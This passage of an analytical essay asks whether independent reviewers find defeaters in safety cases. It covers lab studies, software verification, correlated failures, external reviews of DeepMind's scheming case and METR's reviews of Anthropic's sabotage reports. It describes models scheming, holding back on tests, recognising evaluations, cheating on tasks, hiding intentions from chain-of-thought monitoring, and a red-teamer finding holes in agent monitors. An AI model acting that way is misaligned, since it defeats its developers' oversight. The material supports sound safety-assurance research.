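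The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued from such experiments that sincere dissent is more useful than a devil's advocate's. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, describe an earlier study in which a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. In their own experiment, they varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the role, and measured the number and quality of solutions groups produced. The sincere dissenter was more effective than every version of the devil's advocate, including one known to agree with the arguments assigned to him.

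In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. This is a concern for a company whose internal challengers object because it is their turn. The builder of the cyber suite may treat their objections as a formality and prepare answers without reconsidering her view.

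However, these experiments measure how listeners respond to a critic, not whether the critic finds any flaws. A defeater in a written log needs an answer whether or not the person who raised it was sincere. The experiments are more relevant to undocumented meetings, where the builder can decide how seriously to take an objection.

Appointed critics still seem better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. His results were less conclusive for dialectical inquiry, in which somebody builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with devil's advocates produced better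 assumptions but took longer to plan.

Dialectical inquiry resembles writing a full counter-case, while devil's advocacy is closer to searching the existing case for defeaters. The laboratory evidence slightly favours devil's advocacy, but it comes from short exercises in which nobody had spent months on the original plan.

### Changing the question instead of the person

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a way to reduce bias that needs no second person. Participants had strong opinions about the death penalty and were given evidence on both sides about whether it deters murder. People in this situation tend to find the study that supports them more convincing and to become more certain of their original view. Asking participants to be fair and unbiased did not correct this. It helped to have them ask themselves, at each step, whether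 they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

The builder of the cyber suite could ask whether she would have trusted the tools, the network and the way her team counted successes if the model had scored 70%. If not, she should check them now. Bloomfield and Rushby's counterclaims rest on a similar idea, and the experiment gives that idea some support that doesn't depend on a worked example.

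The participants had strong opinions, but they had not designed the studies they were judging, and their jobs did not depend on the answer. A builder may also ask the question half-heartedly when a release is due. The experiment weakens the case for separate authors only where the bias comes from how the builder thinks about the evidence, because a better question won't help much if she sees a problem and has a reason not to mention it.

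### Incentives, attachment and prior knowledge

The Gujarat experiment is mainly about incentives, the logic problems are mainly about attachment to one's own answer, and the blinding studies are about knowing beforehand which result would be welcome. Separate authorship mainly changes attachment, so the closest evidence for it comes from the logic problems, where participants were also defending what they believed was a different answer.

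| Study | What the researchers separated or changed | Effect | What it mainly concerns | Distance from safety-case work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouche and colleagues | People from their own explanations, by switching labels | 56% and 58% rejected their own explanation | Attachment, mixed with disagreement | Large: short puzzles with known answers |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, two reviews | Assessors from knowledge of who got the treatment, for the same patients | Unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by 36% and 68% | Prior knowledge | Moderate for grading transcripts, large for writing the argument |
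| Moustgaard and colleagues | The same, but across different trials | None on average (ratio 1.01) | Prior knowledge | The same, with more risk of confounding |
| *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* | Judges of scans from patients and treatment | Small differences that rarely changed conclusions | Attachment and prior knowledge together | Moderate: expert judgement, but with a comparison group |
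| Duflo and colleagues | Auditors from the plants' choice and payment, with rechecks and later a bonus | About 80% less false reporting of compliance | Incentives | Moderate for outside auditors, large for in-house authors |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Sincere dissenters compared with appointed ones | Sincere dissent worked better | How people respond to a critic | Large: short discussions, no written log |
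| Schwenk | Appointed critics compared with unchallenged experts | Appointed critics improved decisions | Task | Large: laboratory exercises |
| Lord, Lepper and Preston | Nothing between people, only the question they asked themselves | Less biased reading of evidence | Prior belief | Moderate: mixed evidence, but no job at stake |

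## Whether a second team finds the flaws the first one missed

A second team can be unbiased and still find nothing new. If the builders missed a flaw because it is hard to see, the second team may well miss it too.

Nobody seems to have published a study that directly compares how many serious defeaters builders and a separate team find in the same safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found little serious work even on the broader question of whether safety cases improve safety enough to justify their cost. The main review they discuss relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work, and they consider accounts of large projects little more than detailed anecdotes. They point out that weak evidence does not mean safety cases are ineffective. Companies seldom share their cases or data, and senior managers are unlikely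 to pay for the same assurance work twice so that researchers can compare the results.

The nearest evidence comes from software engineering, where independent checkers are common and a fault is easier to count than a defeater.

### Independent checking of software

In the late 1990s, James Arthur and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on independent verification and validation, the kind of checking that IEEE 1012 covers. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes the design, in which two groups developed software from the same requirements and only one had an independent checking team. The group with the independent team detected errors earlier and removed them in significantly less time. Its finished system also did substantially better when tested for correct operation.

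Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, quantify two of these results. The group with independent checkers found errors a full development phase earlier and halved the effort of removing them. They add that the other group also checked its work, but without independence, so the experiment is closer to the question about safety cases than a comparison between checking and no checking would be.

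Part of the benefit may have come from the checkers' persistence. The group with independent checkers produced much better documentation, which Arthur and Nance attribute to the checkers' constant oversight and their insistence that the developers deal with every anomaly. A company could get some of this benefit by giving an internal challenger the authority to demand answers.

The experiment's main weakness is that each condition had only one group. If one group happened to have better programmers, it would have found its errors earlier with or without independent checkers. Statistical tests on the individual faults can show that the groups differed, but not that independence caused the difference. Arthur and Nance are also committed advocates of independence, and in their subtitle they call working without it "a recipe for failure".

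*A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports the opposite result from real projects. The Software Engineering Laboratory used independent checkers on two medium-size flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar earlier projects on measures such as productivity and reliability. The checkers did not help the process overall or improve the product. The comparison was not controlled, and the earlier projects may have differed in staff or requirements. The laboratory's developers may have been good enough at this kind of software to leave little for anyone else to find, but that is a guess.

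One study covered two groups and the other covered four projects, which is too few to settle whether independent checkers usually find more flaws. Arthur and Nance also cite a 1981 study by Radatz, in which projects with independent checkers detected between 50% and 89% of errors before development testing. These figures don't show what the checkers added, because the developers might have caught many of the same errors themselves.

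Testers with no stake in a program can still choose tests that it is likely to pass. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, found that people mostly chose positive tests, which use inputs the program is supposed to accept. For a program that accepts ages from 0 to 120, entering 35 is a positive test and entering −4 is a negative one. Expertise weakened this preference but did not remove it. The participants tested programs that somebody else had written, so attachment to their own work can't explain the preference.

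A separate author who reran the invented cyber suite exactly as its manual describes would have the same problem. Her position in the company would not prompt her to think of a harder test, such as putting the model in a copy of a real company's network to see whether its score rises when it has less reason to suspect a test.

### Two reviewers and three real safety cases

For their 2006 paper *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available safety cases and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. Two members of the team read each argument separately and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, then compared notes and agreed on which passages contained real fallacies.

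One case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Another was a preliminary study of how to argue for the safety of Europe's airspace as a whole. The third concerned a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation. The table gives the number of fallacies that remained after the discussion, and the number found by both reviewers is calculated from the other figures.

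| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Across the three cases, either reviewer working alone would have found roughly 60% of what the pair found together. This suggests that a second reader is very useful, but part of the difference in the first case comes from how the reviewers marked a repeated error. That case used one faulty inference repeatedly. Reviewer B flagged every instance, while reviewer A flagged the first few and ignored the rest, which reduced the overlap without showing that A had missed anything.

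Even without the type of fallacy to which that inference belonged, though, the reviewers didn't agree any more closely. Between them they flagged 13 other fallacies in the same case, none of which both had found. Each marked two different passages as ambiguous or misleading. Some of this is probably disagreement about what counts as ambiguous rather than a failure to notice something. The discussion afterwards helped with that, and in the waste case it led the pair to drop one of reviewer A's objections because the reasoning A had objected to turned out to be sound.

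The fallacies were often basic. The aircraft case included a claim to have direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of the four premises were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. In the airspace case, both reviewers caught the fallacy of concluding that the whole was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region.

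These are undercutting defeaters, because Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments, not the safety of the airspace or the waste store. Their study is encouraging about one part of premise 4, that people who did not build a method understand it well enough to find defeaters. A careful reader with no specialist knowledge can find gaps in reasoning from the document alone.

The study reviewed documents rather than testing separation, and both reviewers were outsiders, so it can't show whether a builder would have found fewer or different fallacies. It does show that two outsiders can produce very different lists. Neither reviewer was more independent of the authors than the other, so independence can't explain the difference. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that reviewer A found a greater variety of fallacies because he had more training and experience in logic and argumentation.

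### How the missile defence assessment found its launch routes

The missile defence review that both Leveson and Barrett et al. cite in favour of outside scrutiny is known from practitioners' reports. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes the method. Pereira was the system's safety officer at the US Missile Defense Agency, while Lee and Howard worked for an engineering company, so the assessment was less separate from the developer than "non-advocate" might suggest. The analysts had to learn the system from its documents, late in its development. Leveson has said that two people who did not know the system did the work in five months.

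They started from a list of hazards, such as launching an interceptor by accident, and drew a diagram of which people and components control which others. For every command in the diagram, they asked how it could contribute to the hazard in each of four situations:

- Nobody sends the command when it is needed.
- Somebody sends it when it is unsafe.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
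- It stops too soon.

They looked through the documents only after that, to see whether the real system allowed any of this to happen. The worksheets required them to consider every command, and they knew they had finished when none remained.

Pereira and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional system. One of its commands, "fire enable", lets a launch station accept orders to launch. The fire control computer sends it when an operator gives the order and the system has at least one "active" track, meaning a target the software still treats as current. The specification did not clearly define "active". In interviews, the development staff explained that operators choose the rules for marking a track inactive, for example after a confirmed intercept. If an operator switches off all the rules, old tracks stay active indefinitely. A mistaken order would then enable firing immediately,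 even if there were no threat.

In another scenario, the launch station is connected to simulators for a test when somebody connects it to live interceptors. The station reports the change after a short delay, during which a command meant for the test could reach a live station. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives a further example, in which the commands to enable and disable firing travel on different channels, so a delayed "enable" could arrive after the "disable" that was supposed to cancel it. No component has to break in the first two scenarios.

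In the example with the inactive tracks, the analysts asked a good question and the developers knew the answer. A team that had the specification but no access to the developers might have read the word "active" without questioning it. The developers knew about the settings but apparently had not asked what would happen if an operator switched them all off. This is evidence for using a second team that works closely with the developers, though the example is fictional and was chosen to show the method at its best.

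The assessment may also not have been a second look. Each part of the missile defence system had its own safety programme, and many parts had a long separate history, but the assessment concentrated on dangers that arose from connecting them. The radar's engineers, for example, may not have overlooked anything in the radar. Perhaps no earlier team had the job of analysing the whole system, in which case the new findings came from a wider scope as well as from new people and a new technique. Pereira and colleagues do not say how many routes to an accidental launch they found in the real system. The claim that there were a great many comes from Leveson, who invented the technique.

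Other evidence suggests that technique matters a lot by itself. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, reports that her approach gave a more complete analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system than an existing fault tree did, although this is again an inventor evaluating her own method. Experiments on software inspection, which don't have that problem, found that reviewers assigned particular kinds of fault to look for detected more faults in requirements documents than reviewers who read without guidance, while a general checklist did not help. The results were nearly the same for students and professionals. Meetings to pool findings brought no net gain, because the groups lost about as many faults as they added.

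A company could apply this to the cyber suite with little effort. It could ask one challenger to check only whether the tasks resemble real attacks, another only whether the model performed as well as it could, and a third only where the threshold came from. The challengers should write down their objections before they meet.

### Why separate teams miss the same flaws

John Knight, one of the researchers who studied the fallacies, had earlier worked with Leveson on a related problem. Some designers of critical systems run several separately written programs side by side and let them vote, hoping that different programmers make different mistakes. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, and their failures are statistically independent, any two will fail together on only one input in a million. Statistical independence means that one program's failure on an input doesn't change the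 probability that another fails on it, which is different from the teams having no ties to each other.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without working together. The programs had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were statistically independent.

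The programmers had not copied from one another, but some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and several people got them wrong. The experiment tested writing programs, not reviewing arguments, and professional programmers might have made fewer errors. It shows that nobody can work out the combined failure rate by multiplying the separate ones, but it doesn't show that a second version is useless.

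Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained the effect mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Their model is about programs and inputs but works equally well for teams and defeaters. Let *q* be the chance that a team misses a particular defeater. It is low for an obvious defeater and high for an obscure one. Two teams that never communicate both miss that defeater with probability *q*². Averaged over all the defeaters in the case,

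P(both miss) = mean of *q*² = (mean of *q*)² + variance of *q*.

The squared mean is the probability that both teams miss a defeater if their misses are statistically independent. The variance measures how much the defeaters differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, so the teams will both miss the same defeater more often than the squared mean implies, unless every defeater is equally hard to find.

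Suppose the cyber case contains 100 defeaters, and two teams review it separately. Each team misses each of the 50 easy defeaters with probability 0.1 and each of the 50 hard ones with probability 0.7. On average, 25 defeaters will be missed by both teams, because the mean of 0.1² and 0.7² is 0.25. Squaring the average miss probability, 0.4, gives only 16. The difference of nine comes from the variance in miss probability across defeaters, which is 0.09.

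A second team also finds fewer new defeaters than its performance on a fresh safety case would suggest. On a fresh case, it would find 60 of the 100 defeaters. But it finds only 15 of the 40 that the first team missed, because most of those are hard to find.

More separation cannot improve this result, because the calculation already assumes that the teams never talk, share no documents and have no influence on each other. If the second team instead accepted the first team's conclusions, as QinetiQ did with BAE's work on the Nimrod, both would miss the same 40 defeaters. In this example, complete separation therefore lowers the number that both teams miss from 40 to 25, and those 25 are a shared blind spot.

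To do better, the second team has to find different things difficult. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) extended the model to cover this in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*. When the teams use different methods, each has its own miss probability for each defeater, and

P(both miss) = (mean for team A) × (mean for team B) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if both teams tend to miss the same defeaters, and negative if one tends to find those the other misses. Suppose the defeaters that are hard for the first team are easy for the second, and vice versa. Every defeater then has a chance of 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07, of getting past both teams, so together they miss only seven out of 100, even though neither team is better on average than before.

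An exact reversal like this is unrealistic because some flaws are hard for everyone to find, for example when nobody kept the log containing the evidence. But the direction of the effect is a reason to choose a second team for its knowledge as well as its organizational independence. If the builder of the cyber suite is a network engineer, a colleague who studies how models behave when they suspect a test may understand the log line about the artificial network at once, while another network engineer from a rival firm may not.

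A colleague who sees a flaw might keep quiet about it if her bonus depends on the release. Reviewers without such ties are more willing to report a flaw, but spotting it is easier for people whose knowledge differs from the first team's. A company that can afford only one outsider will sometimes have to choose between a lack of ties and different knowledge.

### Estimating what both teams missed

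Comparing two lists of defeaters can also give a rough idea of how many are still missing. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches a second batch. If it includes 40% of the marked fish, she assumes it contains about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose the builders find 30 defeaters in the cyber case and a separate team finds 20, of which 12 are also on the builders' list. The separate team has found 12 of the builders' 30, or 40%. If its 20 defeaters are also 40% of the total, there are about 50:

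estimated total = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50.

Together the teams have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different defeaters, so about 12 remain. The formula is symmetrical, so it doesn't matter which team searched first.

The earlier experiments contradict the estimate's assumption that a defeater found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. When teams share blind spots, they both find the easy defeaters, so the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. The following table applies the formula to the 100 invented defeaters, with each team finding 60 in every row.

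| Assumption about difficulty | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defeaters equally hard | 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Same defeaters hard for both teams | 45 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| Defeaters hard for one team easy for the other | 27 | 93 | 133 | 40 | 7 |

If both teams have trouble finding the same defeaters, they would estimate that five are still missing when there are really 25. If each team is good at finding the defeaters the other tends to miss, they would estimate 40 when there are seven. This is a problem for a safety tool because the estimate is most reassuring when the most defeaters remain.

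Large overlap between the teams' lists is therefore weak evidence that a search is nearly complete, especially if the teams have similar training. The estimate is more useful as a warning when two similar teams' lists overlap little. The formula then suggests that many defeaters remain, and shared blind spots would make the true number even higher. If the teams are very different, a small overlap could just mean that they are good at finding different kinds of defeaters.

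Small counts make the estimate even less reliable. For the airspace case that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed, the formula gives 10 × 8 / 4, or 20 fallacies, of which the reviewers found 14. The estimate would have been about 27 if they had agreed on three fallacies instead of four, and 16 if they had agreed on five.

The company must also give both teams the same draft. If the authors revise the safety case after each round of challenge, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, the second team never sees the flaws already removed, and the overlap between the teams' findings is meaningless. Someone must also remove false alarms and decide which objections are the same before counting. For example, "the network looks artificial" and "the model may be holding back" could be one defeater or two, and the choice changes the estimate.

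Planting known flaws in a draft avoids some of this, because the company knows exactly how many were planted. But it measures only how well the teams find the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

### Language models as a second team

*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposed handing some of this search to software because manual review required expensive expertise. A language model can now read a safety case in minutes and list objections to it. As before, its usefulness as a second team depends on how many real defeaters it finds and how much its omissions overlap with everyone else's.

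Finding serious errors in scientific papers is a similar task. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found about 21% of them. Only about 6% of the errors it reported were among these 91, so it made about 15 other reports for each known error it found. Some of those may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, but an expert would have to read them all to find out.

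Those results are for models available in early 2025, and current models may do much better. The experiment also found that the models rarely found the same errors again over eight runs. Running a model several times on a safety case should therefore turn up more defeaters than running it once, along with more false alarms.

Running the same model again helps less when some defeaters are harder for it to find than others. Suppose that on each run, like the teams above, it misses each defeater in one half of the set with probability 0.1 and each in the other half with probability 0.7. After five runs it will still have missed about eight out of 100. If every defeater had the average miss probability of 0.4, it would have missed about one. More runs won't help with a kind of flaw the model can't recognise at all.

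This is also a problem for the panel of 50 GPT-4o-mini instances that Barrett and colleagues used to judge defeaters. They rightly praise the method as reproducible, but agreement among 50 copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different careers. If the model tends to underestimate how often other models recognise a test, most of the panel will probably make the same mistake.

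Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas they would have agreed only a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even across different designs and companies.

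Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If a developer drafts a safety case with one model and checks it with another, the second model may therefore accept the same weak arguments that the first tends to write.

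Both studies used test questions, and searching for defeaters is more open-ended, so two models that share many wrong answers on an exam might still raise different objections to the 12% score. But as models improve, each one will probably find more defeaters while becoming less useful as a check on the others.

For a safety case, the more important comparison is between the model and the people. A model that finds only eight defeaters, including three that no person had noticed, may be worth the time spent reading its false alarms, whereas one that finds 20 already on the builders' list only confirms that list. A company could find out which kind it has by running the model on the same draft it gives the builders and challengers, then comparing the lists.

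## Outside reviews of frontier AI safety cases

Outside reviewers have examined several real safety arguments about frontier models and published their findings. These reviews are more relevant to the question of independence than evidence from software projects or clinical trials, but none was an experiment. The reviewers usually had less information than the teams that wrote the arguments, and different instructions.

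### Google DeepMind's scheming case

An AI model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In May 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Like the invented cyber case, this is an inability argument, so it does not depend on the model having good goals.

DeepMind first claimed that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, to get past the company's oversight, and would also need situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. DeepMind then claimed, based on results on proxy tasks, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If the first claim is right, lacking either ability is enough to rule out that harm.

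*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They drew up their own list of risk pathways, or ways a model used inside the company could cause severe harm. In one type of pathway, a model weakens the company's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. Two reviewers then searched every element of the argument for defeaters, taking one branch each and criticising each other's work. Others weighed the test results and checked whether the literature DeepMind cited supported its claims. Finally,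 the team wrote three counter-cases.

Many of the findings were about things DeepMind had left undefined. It had not said how much harm counts as severe, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or also the tools and memory staff might give it. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android.

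A more damaging objection concerned stealth. DeepMind had argued that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers offered two examples of people causing severe harm without any stealth, in each case through a single bad change that got past ordinary controls. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

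The reviewers use both examples to rebut the claim about human employees, but Knight Capital's loss was below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike qualifies. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas a saboteur would have to deliberately get a disastrous change approved. That might take some stealth, though perhaps much less than DeepMind assumed. DeepMind's conclusion could still hold even if stealth were unnecessary, provided that a scheming model needs situational awareness and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it.

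The reviewers questioned that branch too. DeepMind had cited two sources as evidence of expert consensus that a misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers read the sources as supporting only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking whether the tasks captured the ability in question, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. They found moderate support for two narrow claims, that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and that it did not reliably show the particular situationally aware behaviour the tasks tested. They found only weak support for the broad claims about the model's abilities in deployment that the safety case needed. They graded the evidence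 in words because they thought numerical probabilities would be too subjective, and because many of the results overlapped. The two graders said that the grading forced them to think carefully, but that they could not use the grades directly.

The first counter-case was that DeepMind's tests could not establish an inability, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was holding back, which was also a worry in the cyber case. The second was an objection to the comparison with human employees, on the grounds that AI systems work faster and may all fail in the same way at once, while the people overseeing them get tired and come to trust them too readily. The third was that testing a product is never enough in industries such as aviation, where assessors also examine how the company works.

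### How far the DeepMind review supports separation

DeepMind already knew about some of these problems. The reviewers praised it for being unusually open about possible defeaters, and their second counter-case extends several that DeepMind had listed. They complained that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk from these defeaters nor explained why it was acceptable. Making a company deal with a doubt it already knew about is useful, but it is not the same as finding a flaw the builders missed.

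Other findings may reflect only what DeepMind chose to publish. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. DeepMind may have had a detailed hazard analysis that it left out of the paper. The reviewers spent part of their four person-months producing substitutes for such documents. They write that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

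The reviewers also had a different task from DeepMind's authors, because they followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. A team inside DeepMind with the same instructions and time might also have come up with the CrowdStrike example.

The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find these problems. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-created the framework, and some of the problems are departures from its associated conventions, such as missing side claims. Their own account suggests that the framework helped less than they think. They had already raised many of the concerns when they first read the safety case separately, although they had studied the framework the week before. When they returned to their early notes at the end, they found significant doubts that the structured work had not developed. One was that the safety case treats scheming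 as an ability a model either has or lacks, when a model could have it in part.

Reviewers with more experience in AI, AI testing and safety assurance identified problems on first reading much more readily than the others. All six came from outside DeepMind, so this is some evidence that expertise matters even among equally independent reviewers.

The CrowdStrike example is the best evidence here for using separate teams, because it challenges a premise of the safety case rather than its notation or a missing document. The outage was so widely reported that DeepMind's authors must have heard of it, but they apparently did not see it as a counter-example to their premise. Confirmation bias would explain that, but so would a belief that an accident is irrelevant to a safety case about scheming.

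### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The DeepMind reviewers could test the published reasoning, but they had few ways to check DeepMind's statements about its own model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had more information when it reviewed Anthropic's arguments. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It is therefore fairly independent financially, but like Britain's AI Security Institute, it depends on developers' goodwill.

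Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, which are in effect safety cases, argue that a model is very unlikely to act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the first report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, from 20 August to 28 October 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, sample data from its alignment tests and a draft review by its own internal challengers. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

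METR agreed that the risk was very low, but one of its questions led Anthropic to correct a claim about its training. The question concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which companies monitor for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and innocent-looking reasoning is then weak evidence that it has none. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

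Finding this undercutting defeater required both an outsider's question and the company's records. An outsider with only the published report could have asked the question but not answered it. Anthropic could have looked at any time but apparently did not look closely until METR asked.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the final issues were new, so more than 11 of the original ones had disappeared. The main remaining disagreement was over the possibility that Opus 4 might reason about bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything down, in a way Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely.

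METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February and March 2026. METR again agreed with the overall conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR was uncertain about this because the model might recognise that it was being tested.

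In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked both models in the same way. These runs and other misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed made METR suspect that there was more misbehaviour to find.

After METR sent its draft, Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic traced the danger of bad goals mainly to reinforcement learning, when other stages of training could produce them too. In a few cases, METR withdrew an objection after Anthropic sent information that was not in the report, so better access also spared Anthropic from having to answer mistaken objections.

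Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments, on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks, had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at such tasks than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

By the time METR finished its review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks. METR writes that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks, which passed with no major incident. A reviewer who had to decide before the release would not have had that evidence.

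### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five had originally answered differently. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

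Anthropic questioned the five worrying answers and accepted the other 11, which resembles the disconfirmation bias that the SCSC group describes. In March METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured those five respondents to change their minds. It later learned more about the conversations and saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but it had read only summaries of them.

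METR returned to the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), because Anthropic had used it again to argue that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. This time Anthropic shared more about the follow-up, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The statement that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold was therefore inaccurate. METR, though independent and expert, had repeated in its March review that all five changed their answers, because it had not seen the details.

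Anthropic also showed METR the survey questions. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50% chance", so even 16 reassuring answers could not establish that the risk was very low. METR also noticed that the survey's title and wording might have nudged employees to play down the model's abilities.

METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with it based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. This is the clearest rejection of a developer's argument in METR's reviews, but it came too late to affect the release.

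Anthropic's internal challengers and METR examined the same sabotage reports, so these reviews come close to the missing comparison between builders and outsiders. But because METR had the internal team's draft while it worked, the overlap and differences between their findings don't fairly measure what each would have found alone.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the reviews that came out in March and May. It did not use that right, and people would probably have noticed a veto because METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports. METR wants future agreements to allow Anthropic only to redact sensitive information.

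### Working inside Anthropic

In March 2026 METR also carried out what GovAI describes as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The researcher tested the systems directly instead of reviewing an argument about them. Each vulnerability is a potential defeater for any safety case that relies on the monitoring. The builders had not found these vulnerabilities, but unlike them, the researcher had three weeks solely to attack the systems.

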